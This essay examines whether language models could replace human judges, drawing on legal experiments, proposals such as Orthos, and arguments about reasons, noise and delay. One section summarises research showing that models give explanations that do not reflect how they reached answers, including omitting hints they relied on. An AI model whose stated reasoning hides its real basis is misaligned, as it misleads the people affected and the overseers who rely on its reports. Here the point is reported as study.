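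Gradoni quotes Albie Sachs, who sat on South Africa's Constitutional Court, as saying that "every judgment I write is a lie". Sachs meant that the calm document conceals the agitated process that produced it. He admits less than Hutcheson did, because an agitated judge may still decide for the reasons she gives. A judge who starts from a hunch may also have to give it up when she tries to defend it. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they cannot find acceptable reasons for the result they wanted and have to change their minds. In those cases the reasons control the outcome even though the judge looks for them only after choosing a result.

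Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges had no real reasons either, this would discredit human courts without helping machines. This is logically correct, but a government choosing between the two has to compare them, and a fault they share gives it no reason to prefer the human. He adds that we know machines lack real reasons, while we can only suspect this of people. We do know it of the monster, because he invented its methods, but it is much less obvious that we know it of a language model. He says the hardest case for him is the jury, which gives no reasons. He suggests that each juror's vote might still rest on a reason that nobody else hears, but he is not sure this is enough.

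The gap between stated and real reasons matters when someone wants to challenge a ruling. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which reveals how a system worked, from one that is only plausible. INACIA, a Brazilian system, sorts cases by whether they are grounded in law and gives specific reasons for each classification. ADELE, developed for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict outcomes but gives only a general description of how it does so. INACIA's specific reasons are more useful to a litigant than ADELE's general description if they are faithful, but an unfaithful explanation is also more misleading when it is specific.

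The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a court uses AI to help decide their case, and EU data protection law gives a similar right for fully automated decisions. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the main purpose of the data protection right is to let people contest the decision, but neither law specifies how accurately an explanation must reflect the actual cause of the decision. Suppose the nurse loses because the system associates her surname with crime, but the reason given in its opinion is patient safety. She will spend her appeal arguing about patient safety. If the higher court finds that argument weak, it will uphold the ruling without ever considering the real cause, as can also happen when the judge is a prejudiced human.

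### Orthos

Gradoni argues that language models can reproduce the rhetoric of human rights balancing whether or not they can strike the right balance. Balancing rarely leads to a provable conclusion, so a court has to persuade people that its decision is reasonable, and language models are very good at writing persuasive legal prose. At a conference in Strasbourg, he heard a judge of the European Court of Human Rights object that AI lacks the "human touch", and he thought the remark missed this strength.

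He proposes using this ability in a system called Orthos, named after the two-headed dog of Greek myth. It would be used by the private bodies that settle disputes about social media posts under the EU's Digital Services Act. Their decisions are not binding and the platforms pay most of the cost, but the potential caseload is huge, since platforms reported at least 3.6 billion moderation decisions in half a year. For each dispute, Orthos would write two complete rulings, one for the user and one for the platform, that are equally carefully written and have the same tone. A person would then choose one, perhaps after some editing.

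Orthos does not exist yet, so in September 2025 Gradoni used ChatGPT in its place. He invented an art student, Amina K., who posts a short video of herself lying motionless among rose petals. A phone on her chest shows her face whispering, "Don't report me, I'm still here". TikTok removes the video as a depiction of self-harm and suspends her account for a week. The exercise took about twelve hours, much of it spent on prompts to improve the ruling in the student's favor. Editing the ruling against her took about an hour.

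The ruling for Amina K. applied the proportionality test and found that removing the video did not protect anyone. It added that even if the removal did, a milder measure was available, and even if none was, the harm to her freedom of expression outweighed the risk. This reasoning is valid because failing any one part of the test makes the removal unlawful. But ChatGPT kept the same "even if" structure in the first draft of the ruling for TikTok, where it makes no sense because the removal must pass every part of the test to be lawful.

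Gradoni links this mistake to research on "Potemkin understanding", which found that language models can define a concept almost perfectly and then struggle to apply it. In Hills's terms, the model could explain the test but could not apply the explanation to a slightly different case. This is good evidence that a model can write eloquently about proportionality without firmly grasping it. But it is only one mistake, and a tired law clerk adapting an old draft might make it too. The instructions also encouraged it, because Gradoni had told the model to write the second ruling in close parallel with the first.

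In the role of Orthos, ChatGPT gave an answer that leaned towards abstaining, on the grounds that the two rulings were mutually necessary. Its answer as itself favored the ruling for the student and predicted that this would not change unless new facts emerged. One conversation cannot show whether that prediction was right.

Gradoni takes what the Strasbourg judge called the human touch to be knowledge of the world. A judge reading a file about a funeral is reminded of funerals she has attended, whereas a model has only texts to draw on. Nobody can say exactly what this knowledge consists of or how it affects moral choices, so he thinks it would be reckless to remove it from decisions with serious moral consequences until we understand it. This argument is more modest than the claim that machines can never understand, and it would no longer hold if researchers identified the missing knowledge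 and showed that it made no difference.

Under this plan the machine writes the arguments and a person makes the moral choice by clicking on one of them. As in the simpler design that Volokh sketches, reading a strong case for each side should make that person harder to fool. But the arrangement also separates the stated reasons from the real ones. The machine writes its reasons before anyone has decided, and would just as readily have produced reasons for the opposite result, while the person who decides gives none. If Amina K. loses and asks why, she will receive an essay that may have nothing to do with why the person chose as they did. Gradoni could fix this by asking the person to add a paragraph explaining the choice. That would take longer, but it would be the only part of the ruling in which anyone explained their actual judgment.

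### What researchers find inside the models

At least some language models contain something that corresponds to the things their text is about. The common criticism that language models only match patterns in text is false of these models if it means that they contain nothing of this kind. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found that the model had developed an internal record of which pieces were on which squares, and that when they altered this record, the model's next moves fitted the altered board.

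Larger models contain similar structure. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked one of the company's Claude models for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They saw it represent Texas internally before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had combined two facts in a sensible order, which is closer to reasoning than the monster's counting of letters.

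This evidence undermines the inference that because a system learned from correlations, it has only correlations to go on. Ebrahimi Afrouzi needs that inference to extend his argument from the monster to every AI trained on data. The evidence doesn't prove that a model understands why exposing the nurse would be wrong. Researchers can compare what they find in a model with the definite state of an Othello board, but they have no agreed account of the morality of privacy to compare it with.

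The evidence on stated reasons is less favourable to machines. The Anthropic researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. Internally, it estimated the rough size of the answer while separately working out the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. The model had apparently learned to add and to explain addition as two separate skills.

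In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions too, and justified it with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer "reasoning" models write out their thinking before they answer, so their reasons are not simply added afterwards, but this helps only partly. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer in their questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

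A model's written reasoning seems to reveal more about how it reached an answer when it could not have reached the answer without writing. A 2025 study by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Balancing values probably doesn't require writing out the steps. A model can reach a view of the nurse's case almost at once and then write several pages to support it, much as Hutcheson did. Its explanation of why she won therefore deserves less trust than the steps it writes out in a long calculation.

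A court could test that account by giving the machine the nurse's case a thousand times, with one detail changed in each version. If the stated reason for her win is that the public did not know her, then making her a member of parliament should count heavily against her, while changing her surname should make no difference. Changing one detail at a time can mislead, because a ruling may rest on two reasons that are each sufficient, so the court would also have to change details in combination. The court could not test a human judge this way, because she would remember the earlier versions and soon guess the purpose of the test.

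## Experiments comparing language models with human judges

Experimenters often study what influences judges by giving different judges versions of the same case that differ in one or two details. Several teams have given language models cases that earlier researchers tested on human judges, and others have asked models to settle conflicts between rights. The results are relevant to the balancing argument because anyone who balances values well should respond to the features of a case that matter and ignore the rest.

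### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 31 US federal judges to uphold or overturn a lower court's decision in a war crimes appeal before the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experimenters varied whether the decision agreed with a precedent they describe as weak, and whether the papers made the defendant sympathetic. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and legal policy but never mentioned what sort of man the defendant was.

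In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like GPT-4o and unlike the judges. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning it decides by the stated legal rule and sets aside sympathy or fairness in the particular case.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o less formalist by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The post infers that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts on one model can't show that, since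 further training can change how a model decides without changing its architecture.

The sample of human judges was small. With 31 judges and two defendants, a gap of 45 points amounts to about seven judges. The precedent was also weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have read the law correctly, and GPT-4o may have given it too much. The case also required little balancing of legal values. No rule required weighing how sympathetic the defendant was against the precedent, so a model that ignored the defendant's sympathetic qualities did not fail to balance legal values.

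### A car accident

In a later experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Half the judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Lawyers call Wyoming's test a rule and South Dakota's a standard, because a standard leaves the judge to decide which connections matter most. Wisconsin had moved away from the place-of-accident rule in *Wilcox v. Wilcox*, the decision that D'Amato's regression could not have produced. The experimenters also varied whether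 the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no sign that sympathy did. In their summary, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, which Lutzi (2023) published on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, they add that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the old rule instead. The judges also leaned towards plaintiffs under both tests. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap the damages.

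Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. Their main result, as quoted in the Czech trade press article *AI jako soudce* (Computertrends), was that GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%. The model invented no sources and made no logical mistakes. Like the judges, it did not favour the sympathetic party. All but one of the other models did less well.

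| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' score of about 50% could reflect either guessing between the two states or applying the place-of-accident rule everywhere. That rule gives the right answer in Wyoming but the wrong one in South Dakota, so a judge who always used it would also score 50%. The weakest models may have gone wrong in the same way.

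South Dakota's standard requires some weighing of one connection against another, and GPT-5 applied it correctly every time. But the experimenters could score the answers only because they had chosen facts that made one state fairly clearly the right answer under the standard. Answers in *Titanic* can't be scored this way. The result shows that GPT-5 could apply a flexible test when the answer was clear, but not what it would do when the considerations were evenly matched.

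The two experiments also differ in their results for human judges. Sympathy appeared to sway them in the war crimes appeal but not in the accident case, so the claim that judges, unlike machines, respond to sympathy rests mainly on the earlier group of 31 judges. Models are not always immune to sympathy either. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, a test of judicial biases published in 2026, found that models gave less weight than people to a person's prestige but showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been wronged.

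### Whether departing from the law shows wisdom

Posner and Saran see the judges' departures from the law as a strength, because a judge who can depart from a rule can avoid an unjust result. Posner made the point jokingly in a public lecture in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago's account. He said that law students are formalists too and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Few people would, but students are unready to be judges for many reasons, including that they have never run a trial, and their inexperience doesn't make them wrong about this appeal.

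If the departures were wise, the judges should have been willing to explain them. None of the judges in the war crimes case mentioned the defendant's character. Either they did not know it had influenced them or they knew it had no place in an opinion. A defendant's good qualities might justify a shorter sentence, but they have little to do with whether the lower court got the law right.

The accident case supports the optimistic reading more strongly. Judges who awarded full compensation may have thought it unfair to cap what a badly injured person could recover, and many people would agree. But a legislature had chosen the cap, and the defendant was entitled to rely on it. The court in *Wilcox* departed from a rule openly, explaining why the old rule served Wisconsin badly, so other courts could accept or reject its explanation.

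The table suggests another reason for doubt, since GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout departed from the law about as often as the federal judges, and nobody takes this as a sign of the models' practical wisdom. The rate of departure doesn't show whether the departures were good ones. To find out, an experimenter would need cases in which the rule's results range from fair to dreadful, and would check whether judges depart mostly in the dreadful ones. One appeal and one car accident are too few cases for this test.

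In the same lecture, according to the University of Chicago, Posner gave a different reason for keeping human judges when a case is very close. If the decision comes down to a coin toss, he would rather have a person toss the coin, so that people can argue about the result. He thereby concedes that the human may decide no better than the machine. Because his argument is about answerability, the experiments do not weaken it.

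### Law or justice, as instructed

A language model that ignores fairness when deciding a case may be unable to recognize it, or may be following instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides the best evidence on which explanation is correct. Katz and Zamir ran six experiments using short written cases in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice to the parties, and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and with legal professionals, including judges.

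Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasoning, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules. People mixed the two, whichever they had been asked to apply. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models. Prompts to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, made the models somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts, so even on GPT-4o the effect of prompting seems to depend on the case.

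Suppose a tenant has 30 days to appeal and files on day 31 because she was in hospital. If a model rejects her appeal when instructed to apply the law but accepts it under a different instruction, it can evidently identify what is unfair about the deadline. The rejection therefore looks much more like a result of following the instruction than an inability to identify the unfairness. Developers train models to follow instructions, and "follow the law" can reasonably be read as an instruction to disregard everything else.

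Another explanation, from Posner, is that models learn law from published opinions, which contain what he calls the official story but not the pressures and sympathies behind it. This fits the war crimes judges well, since they wrote legalistic reasons for decisions that apparently depended on something else. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would learn to follow the reasoning judges give in them.

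Strict obedience to the law can still be a fault in a judge. Most people who tell a judge to follow the law also expect her to notice when the result is grossly unjust, and the participants in Katz and Zamir's experiments seem to have understood their instructions this way. But a judge who quietly extends a tenant's deadline takes something from the landlord, who may have relied on it. Whether she should do so is an old dispute about her role that experiments on language models will not settle.

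Weighing law against justice is also a different task from the balancing in *Titanic* or *S. and Marper*. In those cases the law required the court to weigh one interest against another, so even a formalist would have had to do it. A model could be as rigid as Katz and Zamir found and still balance interests well when a legal test required it. Their results therefore count against using such models where courts rely on judges to soften rules, for example in deciding whether to excuse a late filing, but are much less informative about disputes between free speech and reputation.

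### Free expression cases from Strasbourg

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) test balancing more directly in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They collected 30 recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression, the right at stake in *Axel Springer*. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts and relevant national law from each judgment, and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. The model had to write an assessment and say whether the state had violated the right.

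The researchers tried three prompts. One gave no guidance on method, a second set out the steps that an expert in the Court's case law would follow, and a third had the model work out the steps from the Court's guide. Three senior law students then compared the model's assessments with the Court's in 22 of the cases. They checked whether the model had covered each of four steps, from deciding whether the state interfered with the right to deciding whether the interference was proportionate. They also rated how thoroughly it had done so on a scale from 1 to 5.

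| Prompt | Steps present | Thoroughness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always answering "violation" | – | – | 77% |

Even without guidance, GPT-5.4 nearly always went through the steps, including proportionality. So a recent model does balance when the law calls for it, at least in what it writes. Raina and colleagues still called its analyses "structurally complete but substantively shallow". That seems harsh given that the students rated them around 4 out of 5, though the students were comparing them with a text written by people who had heard both sides.

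The model's predictions were less impressive. The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so answering "violation" every time would have got 17 right. The model did about as well, with 18 right without guidance and 17 with either kind of help. The other five cases are too few to tell whether it can recognise a justified restriction. A wrong prediction doesn't always mean bad reasoning, since the Strasbourg judges disagreed with each other in *Axel Springer*. The facts came from the finished judgments, so the Court had already selected and arranged them, which should have made prediction easier.

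The expert's steps raised the ratings for thoroughness but did not improve accuracy. This casts some doubt on Volokh's persuasion test, which relies on readers' reactions to an opinion, although the students rated thoroughness, not whether they were persuaded. The researchers also had three other models grade the same assessments. The models' grades were consistent but agreed only weakly with the students'. If a court saved money on the persuasion test by replacing the retired judges with language models, the results might mainly show which opinions language models rate highly.

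### When models accept limits on rights

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked models for their own view of a government's action, without reference to legal doctrine. For each of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they had GPT-4.1 write scenarios in which a government restricted the right slightly or severely, in ordinary times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. They used the resulting 144 scenarios in eight languages, including English, for a total of 1,152. Eleven models responded, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement).

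The models accepted restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than in ordinary times or during civil unrest. This distinction is sensible, because a government facing protests has more of a motive to silence its critics than one responding to a flood. The models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the right to education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. Samway and colleagues call this a bias. It may partly reflect the law the models learned from, since many constitutions protect free speech more strongly than housing or education.

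The effect of language is harder to defend. Most models endorsed restrictions noticeably more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which varied the most, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on the same scenarios. Machine translation may explain some of the difference, although translating the scenarios back into English produced close matches. In a country whose courts work in several languages, a model could give a litigant's privacy less weight because of the language her lawyer filed in.

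Many models also gave one answer when they had to pick a number and another when they could write a paragraph. Four people rated 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from them when picking numbers, but nine of the eleven did when writing paragraphs, mostly by accepting more restrictions. Four people are far too few to represent human opinion, but the models' inconsistency between formats does not depend on the human ratings.

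Finally, the researchers told the model at the start of some conversations that it was a staunch defender of individual rights, and at the start of others that it was a staunch defender of government authority. The scores moved substantially in the expected direction. In terms of Alexy's formula, a single sentence changed the abstract weights. Katz and Zamir's models responded to such instructions in much the same way. If a court used such a model, whoever wrote its standing instructions would decide how much liberty weighs against order in every case in which it was used, and the parties might never see those instructions. A legislature could write and publish them, which would be more open than leaving them to a software supplier.

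Unlike court cases, these scenarios included no evidence, statute or opposing lawyers. A human judge's offhand opinion of a curfew might also differ from her ruling on one. The study shows that these models did not weigh rights against each other consistently when they were given no legal framework. It can't show whether a legal test and a full case file would make their answers consistent.

### What counts as reasonable

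Courts often have to decide what is reasonable, such as how long a shop may leave a spill on the floor. There is seldom a correct number to check a model against, so researchers compare models' answers with people's. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) used more than 10,000 simulated judgments to test whether models respond to the same features of a situation as people do. In negligence cases, both gave more weight to whether a precaution was common practice than to whether it was worth its cost, the opposite of what economics textbooks recommend. The models generally responded to the factors that influenced people but often weighted them differently. That difference is a serious limitation for value balancing, because the hard part is deciding how much weight each value gets.

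Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people. About half of the people said what amount of something was reasonable, and the rest said what amount was ideal. Each model answered each question 20 times, giving only a number, without reasoning. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's, but some of the differences went consistently in one direction.

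| Question | Median for people | Median for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models were more favourable than people to the government and perhaps to companies. The most striking figure may have a simpler explanation. American immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so the models may have been recalling that rule rather than making the judgment the question asked for. Similarly, when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, nearly all the models answered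 24 hours, a period that many American states have written into law. People's answers varied much more.

If this explanation is right, part of the tilt towards the government is a tilt towards existing law, the same formalism that appeared in the other experiments. That would suit a court applying the 90-day limit but would be a defect in one deciding whether 90 days was too long. The explanation doesn't apply to the carmaker, since no law sets the share of profits to be spent on safety.

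The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, over 45 or university graduates. Senior judges in many countries fit that description too, so using these models might not broaden a court's outlook. All of these findings are limited by the format, in which answers were bare numbers given without the facts of a case. A judge asked to name a reasonable period of detention would be told whom the government was detaining and why.

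### Differences between models

People disagree about such questions far more than models do, according to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). Using data from an earlier study of what ordinary words mean, the paper calculates that a typical person's answer differs from the average by 21 to 23 percentage points. Three leading models differed from the average by 19.7 to 24.1 points. On this measure, a model is about as representative as a person chosen at random, which is respectable but far from a perfect measure of public opinion.

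Language models can stop agreeing when a question involves values. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions. Each system had to advise someone whether to break a contract to take a more profitable deal, when compensation would leave the other side no worse off. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a promise is worth keeping for its own sake, and a court that bought one of these systems would be taking a side in that debate, possibly without knowing it.

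Developers have replaced most of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, the models that Samway and colleagues tested, and even GPT-5.4. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparisons with judges using the newest models. In the accident case, OpenAI's score rose from 50% with GPT-4.1 to 100% with GPT-5, which suggests that more capable models follow the law more reliably. This result doesn't show whether newer models are better at blending law with fairness, or whether they still switch from one to the other on request.

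### Model output as evidence of what the law means

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked ChatGPT and other models, and suggested in a separate opinion that judges might use them to find the ordinary meaning of words. The idea is appealing because a model trained on billions of everyday sentences may be a better guide to how people use a word than a judge with a dictionary.

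Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that using a language model to interpret legal wording treats a legal decision as a factual discovery. Their example is a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". If a dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying something, the sign would ban prams. To decide whether it does ban prams, or ambulances, a judge has to ask what harm the sign is meant to prevent and how widely to read it. A model can estimate what share of the public would call a pram a vehicle, but someone still has to decide whether that share should settle the matter. Using a model also adds choices, such as which model to ask and how to word the question. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) supports the practical side of this criticism, because it found that models' legal interpretations were unstable and differed from human judgments.

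Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could reproduce public opinion faithfully, its answers would not be democratic. Voters elect legislatures to make law, and nobody has given a simulated survey the authority to say what a statute requires. The objection applies equally to a judge who conducts a real survey or picks the dictionary that suits her.

Agreement with 500 people in the reasonableness experiments is a fair test of whether a model has learned how people think, but it can't show whether the model would decide cases correctly, because a court sometimes has to rule that most people are wrong. In *Tyrer*, a model that perfectly predicted opinion on the Isle of Man would have classed birching as acceptable, but the Strasbourg court ruled against it. This criticism has less force when a model is used to generate arguments from the law's text and purpose, because a judge can examine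 those arguments as she would a lawyer's, without treating the model's agreement as evidence.

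## What human judges cost, and which cases might do without them

A person can accept both arguments and still want machines to decide some cases. Using human judges takes time and money, and a litigant's chances can depend on which judge she gets. Tasioulas himself allows that consistency and savings may outweigh answerability. Someone who thinks that balancing values takes moral understanding might likewise prefer to get a passable decision within a month than wait three years for a wise one.

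### Differences between judges

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. A court where half the judges are much too strict and half are much too lenient may let the right share of people win overall, yet decide many cases wrongly.

Asylum decisions in the United States have varied widely between judges. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Half of the Miami judges granted asylum to Colombians at rates more than 50% above or below the court's average. Success also varied with the judge's gender and earlier career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

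Raw grant rates can exaggerate how much judges differ, because one judge may hear more weak claims than another. A 2008 study by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, controlled for other factors and still found large gaps. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative, and not to avoid deportation, were at least four times more likely to win before the most generous judge than before the strictest.

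The differences have not shrunk. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a research project that publishes immigration court data, reports a range between judges in San Francisco of 4.8% to 97.1% over six years. In New York, the range was 2.6% to 92.4%.

Agreement between judges would not have made these courts fair, however. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges turned down 94% of applicants in June 2026. Grant rates had been falling since the Biden administration, before the Trump administration remade the bench. In two years, 279 immigration judges left or lost their jobs, equal to about 38% of the number serving at the start. Three quarters of the judges who stayed throughout also became stricter. If every judge refused every applicant, the disagreement between them would disappear, but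 refugees would be worse off. Automation could also make such a shift faster, because a government could change a machine's instructions in an afternoon instead of spending many months replacing hundreds of judges.

Supporters of machine judges also cite a study of Israeli parole boards. In 2011 Shai Danziger and two colleagues reported that the boards granted parole in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none just before a meal break. They suggested that tired judges tend to keep the status quo, which means denying parole.

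Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied within months that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session, and they tend to lose more often whatever the time of day. Andreas Glöckner later showed with simulations that scheduling could explain at least part of the pattern. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a board with ten minutes left before lunch may put off a case it expects to grant. The psychologist Daniël Lakens thought the reported effect was too large to be real. The parole study is therefore a poor reason to replace judges, and the asylum figures are a much better one.

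Using one model throughout a court system could remove most of the variation between judges. Every court would have to use the same version, because different models can give sharply different answers to questions of value, as the experiment on breaking contracts showed.

### Delay

At the end of June 2025, the Ministry of Justice counted more than 78,000 open cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. That was about twice as many as before the pandemic. Small claims that went to trial in 2025 took close to a year on average. India's official database, the National Judicial Data Grid, showed more than 50 million pending cases across the country's courts in 2025. India has about 21,000 judges, so that is roughly 2,400 cases per judge.

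D'Amato defended computer therapists by arguing that the alternative is often no therapy at all. That argument fits slow courts better than he thought. A tenant who needs her deposit back to pay for her next flat may give up when she hears that a hearing is 11 months away, and then she has neither a decision nor a judge who is accountable for it.

Machine judges would reduce only part of the backlog. Juries decide guilt in the Crown Court, so a machine would save little trial time there unless it also replaced the jury. It would not help when a witness is missing or no barrister is available. It could help most with cases that depend on a few documents and are delayed only because nobody has read them yet. Governments could also appoint more judges, and a government that has declined to do so for 20 years has a weak argument that the backlog forces it to use machines.

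The Nation (2026) questions promoters' claims that AI will bring fair results to people who cannot afford expensive lawyers or endure long waits. It notes that nearly a century of attempts to make the American justice system apply equally to everyone has achieved little.

### Kieffaber's argument from predictability

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber argues that textualists ought to welcome machine judges on principle. Textualists think judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a statute's words rather than the purposes behind them. Justice Scalia was the most influential textualist.

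Kieffaber imagines a new democracy in 2030. Human legislators write its laws, and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Before doing something, a citizen can type in the plan and learn whether it is legal. The answer binds Judge.AI if a prosecution follows. Case law, judges and lawyers all disappear. He asks readers to assume that the system works, and then argues:

1. Textualism has only one basic aim, which is predictability.
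2. Judge.AI is more predictable than any existing legal system.
3. Therefore a textualist must regard the imagined country as a utopia.

Textualists usually give other reasons too, such as legitimacy and democracy, which he tries to reduce to predictability. He says we want law to be legitimate so that people will follow it, and we want them to follow it because lawlessness is unpredictable. He argues that the purpose of democracy cannot be goodness or freedom, since a large enough majority can vote for evil or abolish freedom, and concludes that predictability is the purpose that remains. He dismisses objections based on the American separation of powers because its purpose was to limit human failings that Judge.AI lacks. He also thinks textualists need not concern themselves with moral objections.

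Kieffaber's argument is weakest where it reduces democracy to predictability. A textualist can value a statute's words because elected representatives chose them, even when they chose badly. Kieffaber admits in a footnote that he could have made his country a monarchy. A king's published decrees would be just as predictable if Judge.AI applied them, yet many textualists would object to being ruled by them, so they must care about something besides predictability. This objection doesn't justify preferring human judges, though, because a machine that applied statutes faithfully would serve democracy as well. Kieffaber could drop his first premise and still have a fairly strong argument against textualists who trust judges more than they trust a faithful machine.

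His assumption that the words settle every case is a more serious problem, because many statutes require courts to decide what is "reasonable" or "proportionate". An editor could use Judge.AI to find out in advance whether a newspaper may name a nurse convicted of possessing cocaine. Such advance answers would be useful, especially to people who cannot afford a lawyer. But the result would be just as predictable if the machine had picked it arbitrarily and stored it, so predictability does not show that the answer came from the text. The nurse would also have nobody to ask why the machine weighed her privacy as it did.

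Kieffaber also rejects the idea that predictability matters because it lets people live freely. He points out that a slave may be able to predict the exact limits of his bondage. He therefore treats predictability as an end in itself. The example better supports the opposite conclusion, that predictability is worth little unless the law has some decent content.

### Equality under a machine

Sparks and Jayaram favour automation for openly moral reasons. They argue that it frees litigants from an official's will. They also appeal to equality, since an official who can stretch a rule for one person and not for another has a higher standing than either. A machine might interpret a rule badly, they say, but never in bad faith, because it has no ends of its own. Designers could also restrict it to the factors that the law allows.

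Sparks and Jayaram borrow an idea from the philosopher Niko Kolodny about old laws. The dead wrote many of the laws we live under, but we have no social relations with the dead, so they cannot be our superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of machines, so people who obey a machine's ruling are not submitting to a superior.

This is truer of a simple program than of a language model. A tax calculator uses only the numbers in its formula, but a language model reads the whole file, including the litigant's name and spelling, so designers cannot restrict what it uses as easily.

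Some philosophers in the same tradition deny that subordination requires a superior. Dorothea Gädeke imagines an armed mugger in a sexist society. He could overpower a man or a woman, but the authorities would punish him effectively only if he attacked the man. On her view, the unequal protection subordinates women even if no mugger ever appears. If she is right, removing officials from the decision does not guarantee equality, because a state could still rank its citizens by giving some a judge and others a machine, as Plato's city did with its two kinds of doctor.

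### Law that stops developing

Crootof worries that automation would stop the common law from developing, since judges build it up case by case. Judges now approach new problems by comparing them with old ones, and they change the rule when the comparisons become strained. The law can change this way over time even if no single case matters much. Judges themselves also change as they age, and those who retire are replaced by people who grew up in a different society.

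She calls the danger "technological–legal lock-in". Once a court has turned its rules into software, changing them takes money, technical staff and political attention. Suppliers may lobby to keep the system as it is, and the people affected may not notice that anyone made a choice. She compares this to American highways and railways that planners placed to keep Black and white neighbourhoods apart. The separation outlasted legal segregation, and people now attribute it to where families chose to live.

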